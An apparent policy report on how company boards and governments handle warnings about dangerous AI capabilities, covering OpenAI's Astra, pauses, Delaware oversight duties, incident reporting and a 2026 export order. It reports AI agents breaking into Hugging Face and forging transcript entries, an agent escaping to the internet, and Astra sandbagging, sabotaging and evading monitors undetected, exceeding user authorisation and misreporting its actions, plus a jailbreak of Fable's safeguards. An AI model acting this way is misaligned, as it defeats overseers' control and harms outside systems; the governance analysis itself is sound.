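The evidence about the safeguards was less convincing than the evidence about the ability. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with attacks, compared with 59% for Sol. An attacker can try many times, although OpenAI had further filters behind the refusals and gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced hacking abilities. In a simulated test that tempted models to attack the surrounding systems, Sol tried to in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

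OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, also acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra was better at controlling what its written reasoning revealed. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. OpenAI noted that these findings came largely from tests with such instructions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The directors needed to hear about both findings together, because a low count is less reassuring from a model that can hide what it is doing.

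The four weeks would also have gone better with more preparation. OpenAI had promised to update its framework before any model reached Critical, because the framework did not yet describe the safeguards for that level. It had last updated the framework in April 2025. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that opposed OpenAI's corporate restructuring, argues that OpenAI was therefore improvising its safeguards when it needed them. The group is a committed critic, but OpenAI conceded much of the point on 18 August when it announced that it would rewrite the framework. A board can ask at any time what the company would do on the day a model reached its highest threshold, and which safeguards still have no written standard.

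### Two triggers and several pauses

Immediately after the Hugging Face break-in in July, which did not involve Astra, OpenAI stopped running its strongest models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed the workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume. The August finding about Astra led to the separate pause in Astra work that fell short of the new standard.

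It is harder to tell which trigger led to the two-week pause in reinforcement learning that OpenAI announced on 18 August. The announcement listed both. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company told reporters the new safeguards were “not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically”. On 1 September, OpenAI wrote that the pause had followed the Hugging Face incident and had served to harden its training systems.

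These statements are compatible if the company had several reasons. But the two-week pause does not prove that a capability threshold can stop training, because an actual break-in had happened first. A board should have the trigger for each measure recorded on the day it takes effect. Otherwise it cannot learn whether its company ever stops because of a test result alone.

### Critics who thought the line was crossed in July

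Some outsiders thought that OpenAI should have invoked the Critical threshold before it tested Astra. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already passed its own red lines* (Nolan, 2026) reported their case four days after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, thought the unreleased model involved very much appeared to meet the definition of Critical. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog, agreed on "a plain reading", because the models had worked through a weekend and combined several previously unknown flaws. In its framework, OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards.

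Johnson also gave the best counterargument. One version of the threshold requires a model to exploit flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws used against Hugging Face may not have included the most severe, such as those that give control of an operating system's core. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about the rating and pointed to its continuing review. In September, OpenAI designated Astra as having reached the threshold and said it was the first model to do so.

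The critics could not prove that the July models were Critical, but they didn't need to if the standard was whether OpenAI could rule it out. A model that has just broken into another company is hard to clear under that standard, which OpenAI applied to Astra 16 days after admitting the break-in. A formal finding in July may have made little practical difference, because OpenAI had already paused much of the relevant work. But it would have forced the company to say which development it was halting and what would allow that work to resume.

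The same critics had disputed an earlier rating. In February 2026, they said that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. Companies usually interpret a vague threshold first and explain their interpretation later. The board's committee could require a one-page explanation before the release, which outsiders could eventually read.

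### Thirty minutes and the burden of proof

On the night before the Challenger launch, the engineers had to prove that it was unsafe to fly. OpenAI's staff seem to have applied the same burden of proof on 27 June 2026. Not For Private Gain recounts that the staff had linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a hacking evaluation, but advised that stopping the evaluation “was not required”. The agents broke into Hugging Face two weeks later.

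In August OpenAI reversed the burden of proof for one class of alarm. When its monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. If the teams cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, even if nobody has shown that anything is wrong.

OpenAI has a second 30-minute target, for how soon the monitoring system should issue an alert after concerning activity surfaces. The two periods can run back to back, so a dangerous run might continue for an hour without anyone breaking a rule. Neither period starts if the monitors detect nothing. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* cites OpenAI's finding that reading a model's reasoning misses some misbehaviour and can lead a model to hide its intentions. Monitoring also uses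 computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models need.

On 20 September, an agent in training that had been given a search task found a gap in the system that translates internet names into addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff stopped the work only after two and a half hours, according to 日本時事新聞. If the alert had top priority, that was about five times as long as the rule allows.

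OpenAI now has a central control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. This shortens the delay after an order, but staff still have to give the order.

OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, apply the same principle to whole training runs, which need a written safety argument before they continue. The Chinese news site Wallstreetcn summarises the procedure. A colleague outside the drafting team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the training team must answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

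Letting any one reviewer veto a decision is a strong protection, because people who want to proceed have to persuade every reviewer. But all the reviewers are executives, and an executive can change his mind under pressure, as Thiokol's head of engineering did. The guidelines give the board's safety committee access to the safety arguments. The committee should also ask for every dissenting report and a record of any withdrawn veto.

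This burden of proof need not stop all work, because staff only have to bring the estimated chance of danger below the action threshold for the measure. Half an hour may be enough for an alert about a single run, but a researcher's warning about a new ability needs the longer timetable described in the previous section. Directors cannot meet within 30 minutes, so they should approve such rules in advance and check afterwards whether staff followed them.

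### Four decisions on four kinds of evidence

| Decision | Evidence | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Tests could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave dangerous help with weapons | Released it with stronger protections |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October 2026 | An agent in training had reached the internet | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models |
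| OpenAI, 28 September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two safety tests | Withheld the release |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | The company expected AI to accelerate its research dramatically | Stated that it had met its threshold |

Anthropic had the least certain evidence in 2025. It went ahead with the release but added stronger protections, including filters against questions about weapons and more than 100 security controls. If the danger was not real, these protections cost the company some money and inconvenienced some biologists.

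OpenAI's September pause rested on the firmest evidence of the four. The agent questioned a chatbot, which did little harm, but it had certainly escaped, and a more dangerous agent could have used the same gap. OpenAI used the 11 days to find the cause and block the route in two independent layers. The pause is a good model because it had a defined task and ended when the task was done.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra concerned the model's behaviour more than its abilities. The company confirmed that the model “didn’t quite meet the bar” for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, its head of safety, said the model was worse than its predecessor at staying within what users had authorised and at reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). OpenAI had reportedly planned to add the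 model to ChatGPT and its coding tool the following month.

Any board could require a new model to do no worse than the last one on a few named tests. This rule is simple and avoids arguments about where to set an absolute threshold. But it would pass a new model that was as bad as the old one, so it works only alongside other requirements.

In an amended securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated research. The company attributed this to what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not to what it had observed in current models. Acting on an expectation gives the most time to prepare, but saying that a threshold has been met does not by itself restrict anything. Anthropic's directors should have asked that same day which work would change as a result and who would ensure that it did.

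The two companies also disagree about pausing. Anthropic did not follow OpenAI in August, saying its safeguards prevent the kinds of misbehaviour that might call for a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to pause training if a model's abilities outran the company's ability to control it. It then withdrew the commitment, arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections. Anthropic can still pause but is no longer committed to doing so, and directors who want such a commitment will have to adopt one themselves.

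### What Delaware law requires of directors

Directors of a Delaware company have a duty of oversight, which dates from a 1996 ruling about the health-care company Caremark. They must try in good faith to set up a system that tells them whether the company is obeying the law. Later courts recognised that directors breach this duty if they set up no system at all, or if they have one and consciously ignore its warnings. The judge in Caremark called such a claim “possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law” on which to win. Investors who sue seldom succeed, because they have to show bad faith, and carelessness is not enough.

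*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made the duty more demanding. Blue Bell Creameries had sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and three people died. The board had no food safety committee and did not require managers to report to it on food safety. Managers had received worrying reports for years, but the board's minutes did not show that directors had heard of them. The company replied that it had safety manuals and that government inspectors visited its plants. Delaware's Supreme Court held that this did not show that the board itself had tried to monitor the company's most important risk, and it let the case proceed.

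The 2021 Boeing ruling is closer to the situation of a board that has received a warning. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another crashed in March 2019, killing 157. Investors argued that the directors had no system for overseeing aircraft safety and had treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. The court accepted that the first crash was a red flag that the directors could be liable for ignoring. In both cases the courts ruled before trial, assuming that the investors' accounts were true. The Boeing case settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

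Dangerous capabilities are arguably as central a risk for an AI company as listeria is for an ice cream maker. A board would be wise to have a committee for them, regular reports and a rule about which warnings must reach it. Directors who receive a written warning and neither discuss it nor record a reason for dismissing it create the kind of evidence that investors used against Boeing.

The duty is much weaker when a warning is not about a breach of law. In 2022 the same court dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company. Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in its updates, and investors complained that the board had not discussed cybersecurity for more than two years. The judge found no bad faith, and the investors had not alleged that the company itself broke the law. The duty may be just as weak for a warning that Model K can break into hospitals, since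 building such a model is not an offence.

California's SB 53 narrows the gap by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties if they do not. A warning that a company is breaking its framework is therefore a warning about legal compliance, which is what the duty of oversight covers. How much this helps depends on what the company put in the framework. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and European law. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI's promise to stop developing a model that reaches Critical appears only in its older Preparedness Framework, which is voluntary, so OpenAI could probably break that promise without violating SB 53.

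A board that paused Model K at an estimated 30% chance of danger and wrote down its reasons would be taking little legal risk, because courts rarely second-guess an informed decision made in good faith, even when it loses money. OpenAI and Anthropic are also public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside investors' returns. OpenAI's directors have a stricter duty. When the company restructured in 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that its directors would consider only its mission, not investors' returns, when deciding on safety and security.

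### What safety committees and trusts have done

Few companies have published clear rules about when a board would step in. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the 2025 review cited earlier, graded twelve companies' policies and treated board oversight as part of good governance. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and companies generally failed to specify the capabilities at which they would pause development. A board will often be unable to tell from such a policy when it should intervene.

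OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more power than most. It belongs to the nonprofit foundation that controls the company, and it can require safeguards, including halting a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally asked for a delay. He said its requests for more data had delayed a model many other times, and that the company had not pushed back.

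This testimony is the best public evidence that a board committee can delay an AI model, but it does not identify the models or the reasons. A committee that meets no resistance may be respected, or it may be asking for very little. It is also unclear what the committee did in the summer of 2026. None of the four posts OpenAI published about Astra between 7 August and 3 September mentions the board or the committee. The company did say that the committee was overseeing the review of the Hugging Face break-in, but it did not say whether anyone had told the committee about the escapes beforehand.

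The committee's members are part-time. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence in September 2026 that the foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. Apart from Kolter, every director of the foundation also sat on the company's board. OpenAI had agreed that by late October it would name a second director who sat only on the foundation's board, but it had not yet done so. The two newest directors run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers.

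The committee also gets involved late, after OpenAI's leadership has accepted or rejected the Safety Advisory Group's advice. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which a campaigning organisation grades AI companies, recommends removing leadership's power to overrule the group. That would give a group of employees the final say on some of the company's largest decisions. A milder rule would let leadership overrule the group only with the board committee's prior agreement.

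At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust influences the board mainly through appointments. Anthropic designed it in 2023 so that trustees with no financial stake in the company would eventually choose a majority of the directors. As Anthropic described the arrangement, a sufficiently large majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Trustees who are alarmed by a test result can ask questions, press the directors and request an outside review, but replacing directors is a poor way to restrict a model within days. The trust is therefore better suited to choosing directors who would act on a warning than to acting on one itself.

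### The case for leaving the decision to management

A sceptic would keep boards out of these decisions altogether. Most directors cannot interpret a transcript of a hacking test, and they learn about the test from the executives they are supposed to check. Boards meet a few times a year, and the September incident was over within three hours. If boards intervene often, executives may leave safety to them. Directors also answer, in practice, to investors. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) cites a report that some Anthropic investors wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to tone down his warnings about AI, although another investor called the warnings credible.

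Directors need less expertise than it seems, because they only have to decide how large a risk the company may take while specialists disagree about what a transcript means. But a committee does need at least one member, like Kolter, who can tell when an answer is evasive.

The committee's dependence on management is the more serious problem. In October 2026 Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three safety employees whom OpenAI had dismissed, wrote to the committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another advisory council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they introduced themselves "for those of you who do not know us" and wanted the recipients to hear their account directly. Korbak had been METR's contact during its investigation, so a committee overseeing the company's own review of the break-in should have known him already. The committee would probably benefit more from two or three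 staff of its own, with access to the company's systems, than from another expert director. Embedded evaluators who can report to it would also help.

The sceptic is right that boards are too slow to manage an incident, and directors should not try. Standing rules such as the 30-minute pause let staff act before the board does. The board is more useful over the following days, when staff want to resume work and somebody has to ask whether anything has changed. Executives will also keep responsibility for safety if the board acts mainly in the cases listed earlier, such as when a manager has overruled the safety group.

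Investors are the hardest part of the objection to answer. OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Altman in November 2023, but he was back within days because staff threatened to leave. A board that can act only by removing the chief executive will rarely dare to do so. An order that keeps Model K off the internet until Wednesday is much easier for everyone to accept, and few employees would resign over it. The directors can defend the order more easily if they adopted the rule behind it months earlier, when nobody knew which model it would delay.

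The directors could also make it easier to add a restriction than to remove one. Either the chief executive or the committee could impose an interim measure alone, but lifting it early would require both. This might delay a harmless model by a few extra days, but it would prevent an executive facing a release date from ending the pause alone.

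## What a government should do with a warning

Suppose the developer of Model K takes the last measure on the board's list and tells the government. On Thursday the chair of the safety committee calls Washington and reports a 30% chance that the model can break into well-defended networks. She adds that only twelve people still have access and that a second test should finish on Tuesday. No office is the obvious one to call. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small testing office in the Commerce Department, could judge the evidence but cannot issue orders. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in the same department, can restrict a model but does not test models. Hospitals with vulnerable networks would not hear about the warning unless an official decided to tell them.

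### What companies must report, and how soon

No federal law requires an AI developer to report what its safety tests find. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required this for the most powerful models, but President Trump revoked it on the first day of his second term. State and European rules require some of this reporting.

| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline for an incident |
|---|---|---|
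| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed | The European Commission's AI Office | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

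Illinois has also passed a law, SB 315. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* describes the three state laws as parts of a harmonised approach, but a company that has an incident would still have to meet the shortest deadline that applies to it.

These deadlines are less strict than they look, because they run only from when the company discovers the incident or, in Europe, learns that its model was involved. A company that monitors its models badly therefore gets more time.

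### A suspicion rarely has to be reported

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve harm: death or injury from the theft or alteration of a model, death or injury from a loss of control over a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Nobody has to be hurt, but the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and it must show that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

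Model K broke into test networks because testers told it to. It didn't harm or deceive anyone, so its developer has no incident to report. The California government should still learn about it eventually, because large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. But if a warning arises the day after a developer sends one summary, the state may not learn of it until the next.

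Even a real break-in can fall outside California's definition of a reportable incident. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so the state's best argument for requiring a report would have been that the agents had deceived OpenAI. They did falsify entries in some transcripts, but OpenAI could have replied that a few small forgeries did not show an increased risk of catastrophe. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has pointed out that companies are under more pressure to disclose incidents that harm outsiders than those they contain internally (CNAS, 2026). Officials may therefore be seeing only a small share of incidents.

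European rules come closer to requiring companies to report a suspicion. Companies that have signed the Code must report on a model's risks when they put it on the EU market, and must update the report if they have reason to think its conclusions no longer hold. A company could therefore have to report a jump in the capabilities of a model already on sale. The duty is much less clear for a model that only the developer's own engineers use.

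Lawmakers could also require companies to report suspected capabilities. In *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee (2024) argue for this because a report about a capability can arrive before anyone is hurt. But it is difficult to define what companies should report. Many of the experts interviewed for a longer study by the same team thought current definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. If the duty is vague, companies will report anything from almost nothing to everything, depending on how cautious they are.

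A simpler rule would give a company 72 hours to tell the government once the company itself concludes, under its safety framework, that it cannot rule out a dangerous capability, or once a written warning about one reaches its board. Officials would not need to define the capability. But some executives would avoid writing such conclusions down, so the rule would work only alongside the whistleblower protection described earlier.

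### Two late notices

Companies can take months to tell the authorities about an incident, judging by two minor cases in 2026. In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian portal for data on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age, an Australian technology magazine. In July Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in telling them "unacceptable".

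People have described both delays as lasting two months, but Australia's ran from June to September, which is at least two months and could be nearly four. The Philadelphia figure includes the time Anthropic took to notice what its model had done and the time it then took to report it. A legal deadline that runs from discovery would shorten only the reporting time.

Neither incident did much damage. The police site marked the tip as spam, and Australia's prime minister called the direct effects of the breach minor, though he also called the incident "completely unacceptable". Companies might well move faster after a serious incident. OpenAI told the public about the Hugging Face break-in a day after finding the evidence against its agents. But officials can't assume that a company will recognise a serious incident at once. The institution affected may be the best judge of how serious it is;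 only the Australian government, for example, knew exactly what was behind that portal.

SB 53 would probably not have helped either victim, because neither event injured anyone and the ordinary reports go to an office in California. A better rule would require the developer to tell the affected system's owner and the developer's own government at the same time, within a day of finding good evidence that its model had been in that system.

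### An office to receive warnings

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes handling dangerous AI capabilities much as the software industry handles security flaws, where whoever finds a flaw tells the people who can fix it before the public hears about it. A company's employee, a government tester or an independent researcher could report a capability to a coordinator inside government, who would sort the reports and send the important ones to those who can reduce the danger. The developer might restrict the model while agencies secure the systems it could attack, and companies that rent out computing power might tighten their own security. One agency would lead the response to each kind of danger, such as the Department of Energy for nuclear weapons.

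The shorter paper by Kraprayoon and colleagues puts the coordinator in BIS, with 15 staff and an initial budget of $8 million a year. They expect 100 to 1,000 reports annually, which works out to $8,000 to $80,000 per report. At 1,000 reports a year, each employee would handle more than one a week, which leaves time to sort them but not to test anything. If a danger could kill hundreds or thousands of people, the President and the National Security Council would take over.

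Events since 2024 suggest that the office should be housed elsewhere. BIS has since forced two of Anthropic's models off the market, so companies may hesitate to send it ambiguous test results. Kraprayoon and colleagues themselves observed that companies might worry less about reporting to CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, because it is not a regulator. In American aviation, pilots similarly report near misses in confidence to NASA instead of to the agency that can suspend their licences.

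CAISI would have to grow first. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) puts its staff at roughly 30 and its total funding since 2024 at about $30 million, around a tenth of what its British counterpart spends. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a larger version that could give the President emergency assessments. It would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run.

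Jen Easterly, who led the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) from 2021 to 2025, is more concerned with what happens after the reports arrive. In August 2026, in *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, an article carried by the Oman Observer, she proposed a weekly council. Technical leaders from the AI companies would review incidents, near misses and new capabilities, including foreign ones, with senior intelligence and security officials. Each meeting would produce a classified assessment for one senior White House official, who could order more tests, convene an emergency response or take the matter to the President. Easterly says this needs no new agency or law. At CISA she ran a similar forum in which rival companies shared information about threats, but it didn't meet weekly and nobody was obliged to act.

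Betts complained that failures usually happen among the people who receive warnings. Naming one official addresses this, since that person could not later claim that the matter was somebody else's. Easterly wants the council mainly to ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation of the evidence is, and what to do if it is true. This is riskier, because American analysts did something close to it with Iraq, where each weak report made the others seem more credible. Her assessments would list the evidence on both sides, which helps, but they should also give a probability for the dangerous explanation and set out the best innocent one.

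O'Brien's coordinator and Easterly's council would work well together. The coordinator could take reports at any hour, so that urgent warnings don't wait for the council's weekly meeting, and the council could look for patterns across companies that wouldn't show up in any single report.

### The order of 12 June 2026

The United States had neither body in June 2026. On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, and anyone could use it. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work.

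Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way past some of Fable's safeguards. Their prompts got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Rasser says that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly passed the findings to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and that a 24-hour scramble followed. An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

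At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It barred foreign persons anywhere, including Anthropic's own employees, from accessing either model without a licence. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence. As the company understood it, the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular set of code and fix the flaws. It said the flaws in the demonstration it had reviewed were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. The company argued that if the government recalled models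 for this, no developer could release a new one. But it repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Two days before the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory outside testing.

*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Anthropic spent the next two weeks examining the report with the government and Amazon. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same attack code. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

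On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the conditions from a letter by Lutnick. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls.

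In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order. He explained that it was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs an export licence (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but they need not approve these letters. Kessler denied that the order was based on a telephone call and said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk. When a member of Congress asked whether BIS had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISI. The government has not published any such evaluation.

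### Prudence, error or political pressure

An official could defend the order as prudent without relying much on the flaws Amazon found. Fable contained a model with exceptional hacking ability, and someone had got past part of its protection within three days, so a method that got past more of it might have followed. The official quoted by Axios wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, possibly within weeks. On this view, the order was a reversible way to give the government that time.

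The retests are the best evidence that the order was a mistake. If a small, older model can produce the same attack code, the code is almost no evidence that the jailbreak unlocked something new. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but anyone with access to the other models and Amazon's report could repeat the comparison, probably within a day. Officials could have asked for it on Friday afternoon. They could also have asked Anthropic to divert far more security-related requests to a weaker model over the weekend, as Fable already did with some blocked requests.

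Others suspected the order was political. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use of its models. A senior Pentagon official had publicly called Amodei a liar. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that it was unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic's models. The conditions for lifting the order covered future models, which went well beyond fixing one jailbreak. AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* concludes that the department "strong-armed" the company.

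There is also evidence against the political explanation. On 26 June OpenAI, which had no such quarrel with the administration, limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a few partners at the government's request. Officials also seem to have asked Anthropic for a voluntary pause before ordering anything. But the comparison between the companies is inconclusive, because only Anthropic received an order.

The retests make error the most persuasive of the three explanations for why the government kept the ban in place for 18 days. A weekend-long ban would have been much easier to defend. The explanations can overlap, because officials who distrust a company may sincerely find a weak report about it alarming. A written finding would have let outsiders see whether the government had better evidence than Amazon's report. Without one, the government asked the public to trust it, and some European lawmakers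 concluded that Washington had a "kill switch" over technology their countries used.

Amazon's motives were mixed as well. Rasser calls it a competitor of Anthropic, but it also sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service. Its report therefore deserved a quick independent test, like any warning from a source with a stake in the outcome.

### The cryptography disclosure

Six months later the government handled a warning quite differently. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and told the US government before the public. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. The companies said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American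 standards, which are designed to resist attack by quantum computers. Both companies now plan to adopt those standards earlier than they had intended, in the first half of 2027.

The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the Americans had briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and relevant to algorithms in use. The agency too saw no immediate threat. On 2 December, three days before the announcement, the US National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the newer standards.

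| | June: Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | December: cryptography |
|---|---|---|
| Who told the government | Reportedly another company's chief executive | The developers themselves |
| Independent support | None published when the order took effect | A second company's separate discovery and a second government |
| First public action | The models disappeared | Network operators got advice on what to change |
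| What stayed secret | The government's reasons | The algorithms and the methods |

December's warning was easier to handle. Specialists can check a mathematical result, but nobody can check in the same way whether a model might break into hospitals. The newer standards also already existed as a remedy. Officials who receive a report like the one on Model K will seldom have either advantage, but they can follow the same order by confirming the finding privately, then warning the people who can defend themselves, and then telling the public what to do.

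Secrecy had drawbacks even here. Bitcoin's price fell sharply, and investors had to guess what the weaknesses affected. The Financial Times reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. Two companies found the weaknesses separately, so a third may soon find them too and may be less careful. Secrecy is therefore useful only if people use the time to replace the vulnerable systems.

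### What officials may do now, and what Congress might allow

On 2 June, ten days before the administration acted against Anthropic, Trump signed an order that lets developers voluntarily give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before release. He had called off the signing of an earlier version hours before the ceremony because he worried that it would hamper companies, as Easterly (2026) recalled in *Trump Is Finally Facing Reality on A.I.* The draft had allowed 90 days, according to a LessWrong post, *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*. The order also tells agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities and explicitly rejects any licensing requirement.

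A White House official said agencies had finished the detailed framework by the 1 August deadline, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages*. By mid-October the government had not published it. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A researcher with an ambiguous result has a practical reason to ask the same questions, because few AI company employees have the clearance to read classified rules.

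Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has tools to limit the spread of their models if they do not follow the voluntary process. But a court may strike down those tools. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce had long held that remote use of software is not an export, and that this position remains in three of its published opinions. Congress is considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that Commerce does not already have it. Legion LegalTech, a customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued over the June order on these grounds.

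The European Commission has firmer authority. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information about general-purpose models, test them and, if necessary, require a company to restrict or withdraw one from the European market.

Members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals by 4 December 2026, according to a summary in Transformer. None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

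| Proposal | What sets it apart | Likely use for a warning about an unreleased model |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards | The regulator could act, but would have to judge each case without a fixed standard |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model | Strong just before release, weaker while only staff use the model |
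| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies and makes developers liable when models act against third parties in unintended ways | Officials might see the evidence as soon as management does, but most measures would take 18 months to start |

Amodei published his own plan in November. He opposes a general pause but wants mandatory risk assessments, outside tests, embedded evaluators and a government power to block risky training. He also wants companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This wait would be particularly useful for ambiguous warnings, because people could check them before the model helped build its successor.

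The SAFE AI Act would best suit a case like Model K, because the danger arises while the model is still inside the company. Until something like it takes effect, an official who hears of an unreleased model can rely mainly on persuasion and a legally doubtful export control. In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) expect improvised responses to work less well against future risks.

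### Capture, leaks and overreach

Critics fear that any agency supervising AI companies would come to serve the companies' interests. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Large companies can afford tests and paperwork that might ruin a small rival, and they can hire the officials who write the rules. Companies also choose which parts of their proposals to work out in detail. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that a plan from OpenAI was much more specific about overriding state laws than about how to measure danger.

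Rasser replies that the government is easier to capture without an agency. By his account, one company's private report to a cabinet secretary in June led to a worldwide ban with no independent check. He would give the agency's leaders fixed terms, make them wait before joining a company they had supervised, fund the agency from taxes instead of industry fees, and have it publish unclassified findings. His reply is a good answer to the charge that review leads to capture, but a weaker one if Congress underfunds the agency, which would then have to borrow the companies' own experts.

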